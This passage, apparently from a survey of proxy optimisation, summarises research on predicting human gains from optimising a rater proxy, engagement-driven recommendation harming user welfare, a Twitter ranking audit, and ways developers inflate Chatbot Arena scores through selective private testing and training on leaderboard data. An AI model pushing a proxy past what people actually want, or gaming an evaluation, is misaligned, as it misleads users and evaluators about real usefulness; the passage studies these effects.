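Optimising a proxy often does improve what people think of the results, and developers would like to know by how much before they start. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate this from items that several people have rated. One rater's scores can serve as the proxy, and the average of the others then stands in for the true reward. If d is the KL divergence from the starting distribution, the expected gain is approximately

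A × √d + B × d

The coefficient A equals √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the other raters' scores, times the standard deviation of those scores. B is negative if the gain starts to level off and positive if it grows faster than expected. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1 point and B is −0.3, then A is 0.71 and the predicted gain at d = 0.1 is 0.22 − 0.03 = 0.19 points. Two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B and therefore different gains.

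Choi and colleagues tested the method on ratings of summaries, translations and stories, and with GPT-4o as the judge. For each of 50 random splits, they estimated the coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. These predictions were more accurate than those that used A alone, assumed no gain or relied only on how well raters agreed. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain was about half the idealised gain at the same KL, and they had to use a separate reward model instead of people.

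In these cases a proxy helps, but only under gentle optimisation. The tests stop at d = 0.1, and even picking the better of two answers gives a KL of 0.19. A negative B doesn't predict a later fall in the true reward. Because other people's ratings stand in for the true reward, the method can't detect a bias that all raters share.

### Engagement and what users want

Online platforms were optimising for behaviour such as clicks and time spent long before chatbots existed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people who choose partly on impulse and partly on reflection. A platform that measures only behaviour can't tell whether someone stays because the content is good or because they find it hard to stop.

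In a simplified example, a visitor comes for one item worth 3 points to them. Each further item leaves them 0.5 points worse off, counting the lost time, but with probability p the next item is tempting enough that they continue.

| Probability p | Average items per visit | Average value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.5 |

More tempting content raises engagement and lowers the value of each visit. Above p = 6/7, a visit has negative value, and users who realise this will leave for good. Kleinberg and co-authors find the same pattern in their model, where engagement climbs steadily until users suddenly quit. They also show that if the platform instead makes the further items worth having, people stay longer because they want to, and engagement and welfare rise together.

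In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter by asking users about tweets chosen by its engagement-based ranking and tweets from a chronological feed. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all tweets but did not prefer the political tweets it chose, so engagement was a useful proxy overall but a poor one for politics.

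The audit also ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and hostile content but risked showing people less from the other political side. What people say they want is still only a measured reward, although here it is independent of their clicks. The audit covered a short period in early 2023, so it shows a gap at one moment. *Impatient Bandits* comes closer to testing regret over time because it followed algorithms for recommending Spotify shows over many rounds, though only in simulation.

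### Chatbot leaderboards

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes two ways developers could raise a model's score without a matching gain in usefulness.

One way to raise a leaderboard score is to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. On the leaderboard's scale, that error would raise a model's predicted share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%. The error comes from luck, so it disappears if the chosen version receives enough new votes.

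The other way is to train on data from the leaderboard. In one experiment, adding such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test with similar questions, with no corresponding gain on MMLU. The model may have become more useful for the kinds of questions visitors ask, which the votes do measure. But the operators share more data with some companies than with others, so a higher rank may reflect better access to data about voters' tastes. That advantage would persist in new votes from the same visitors.
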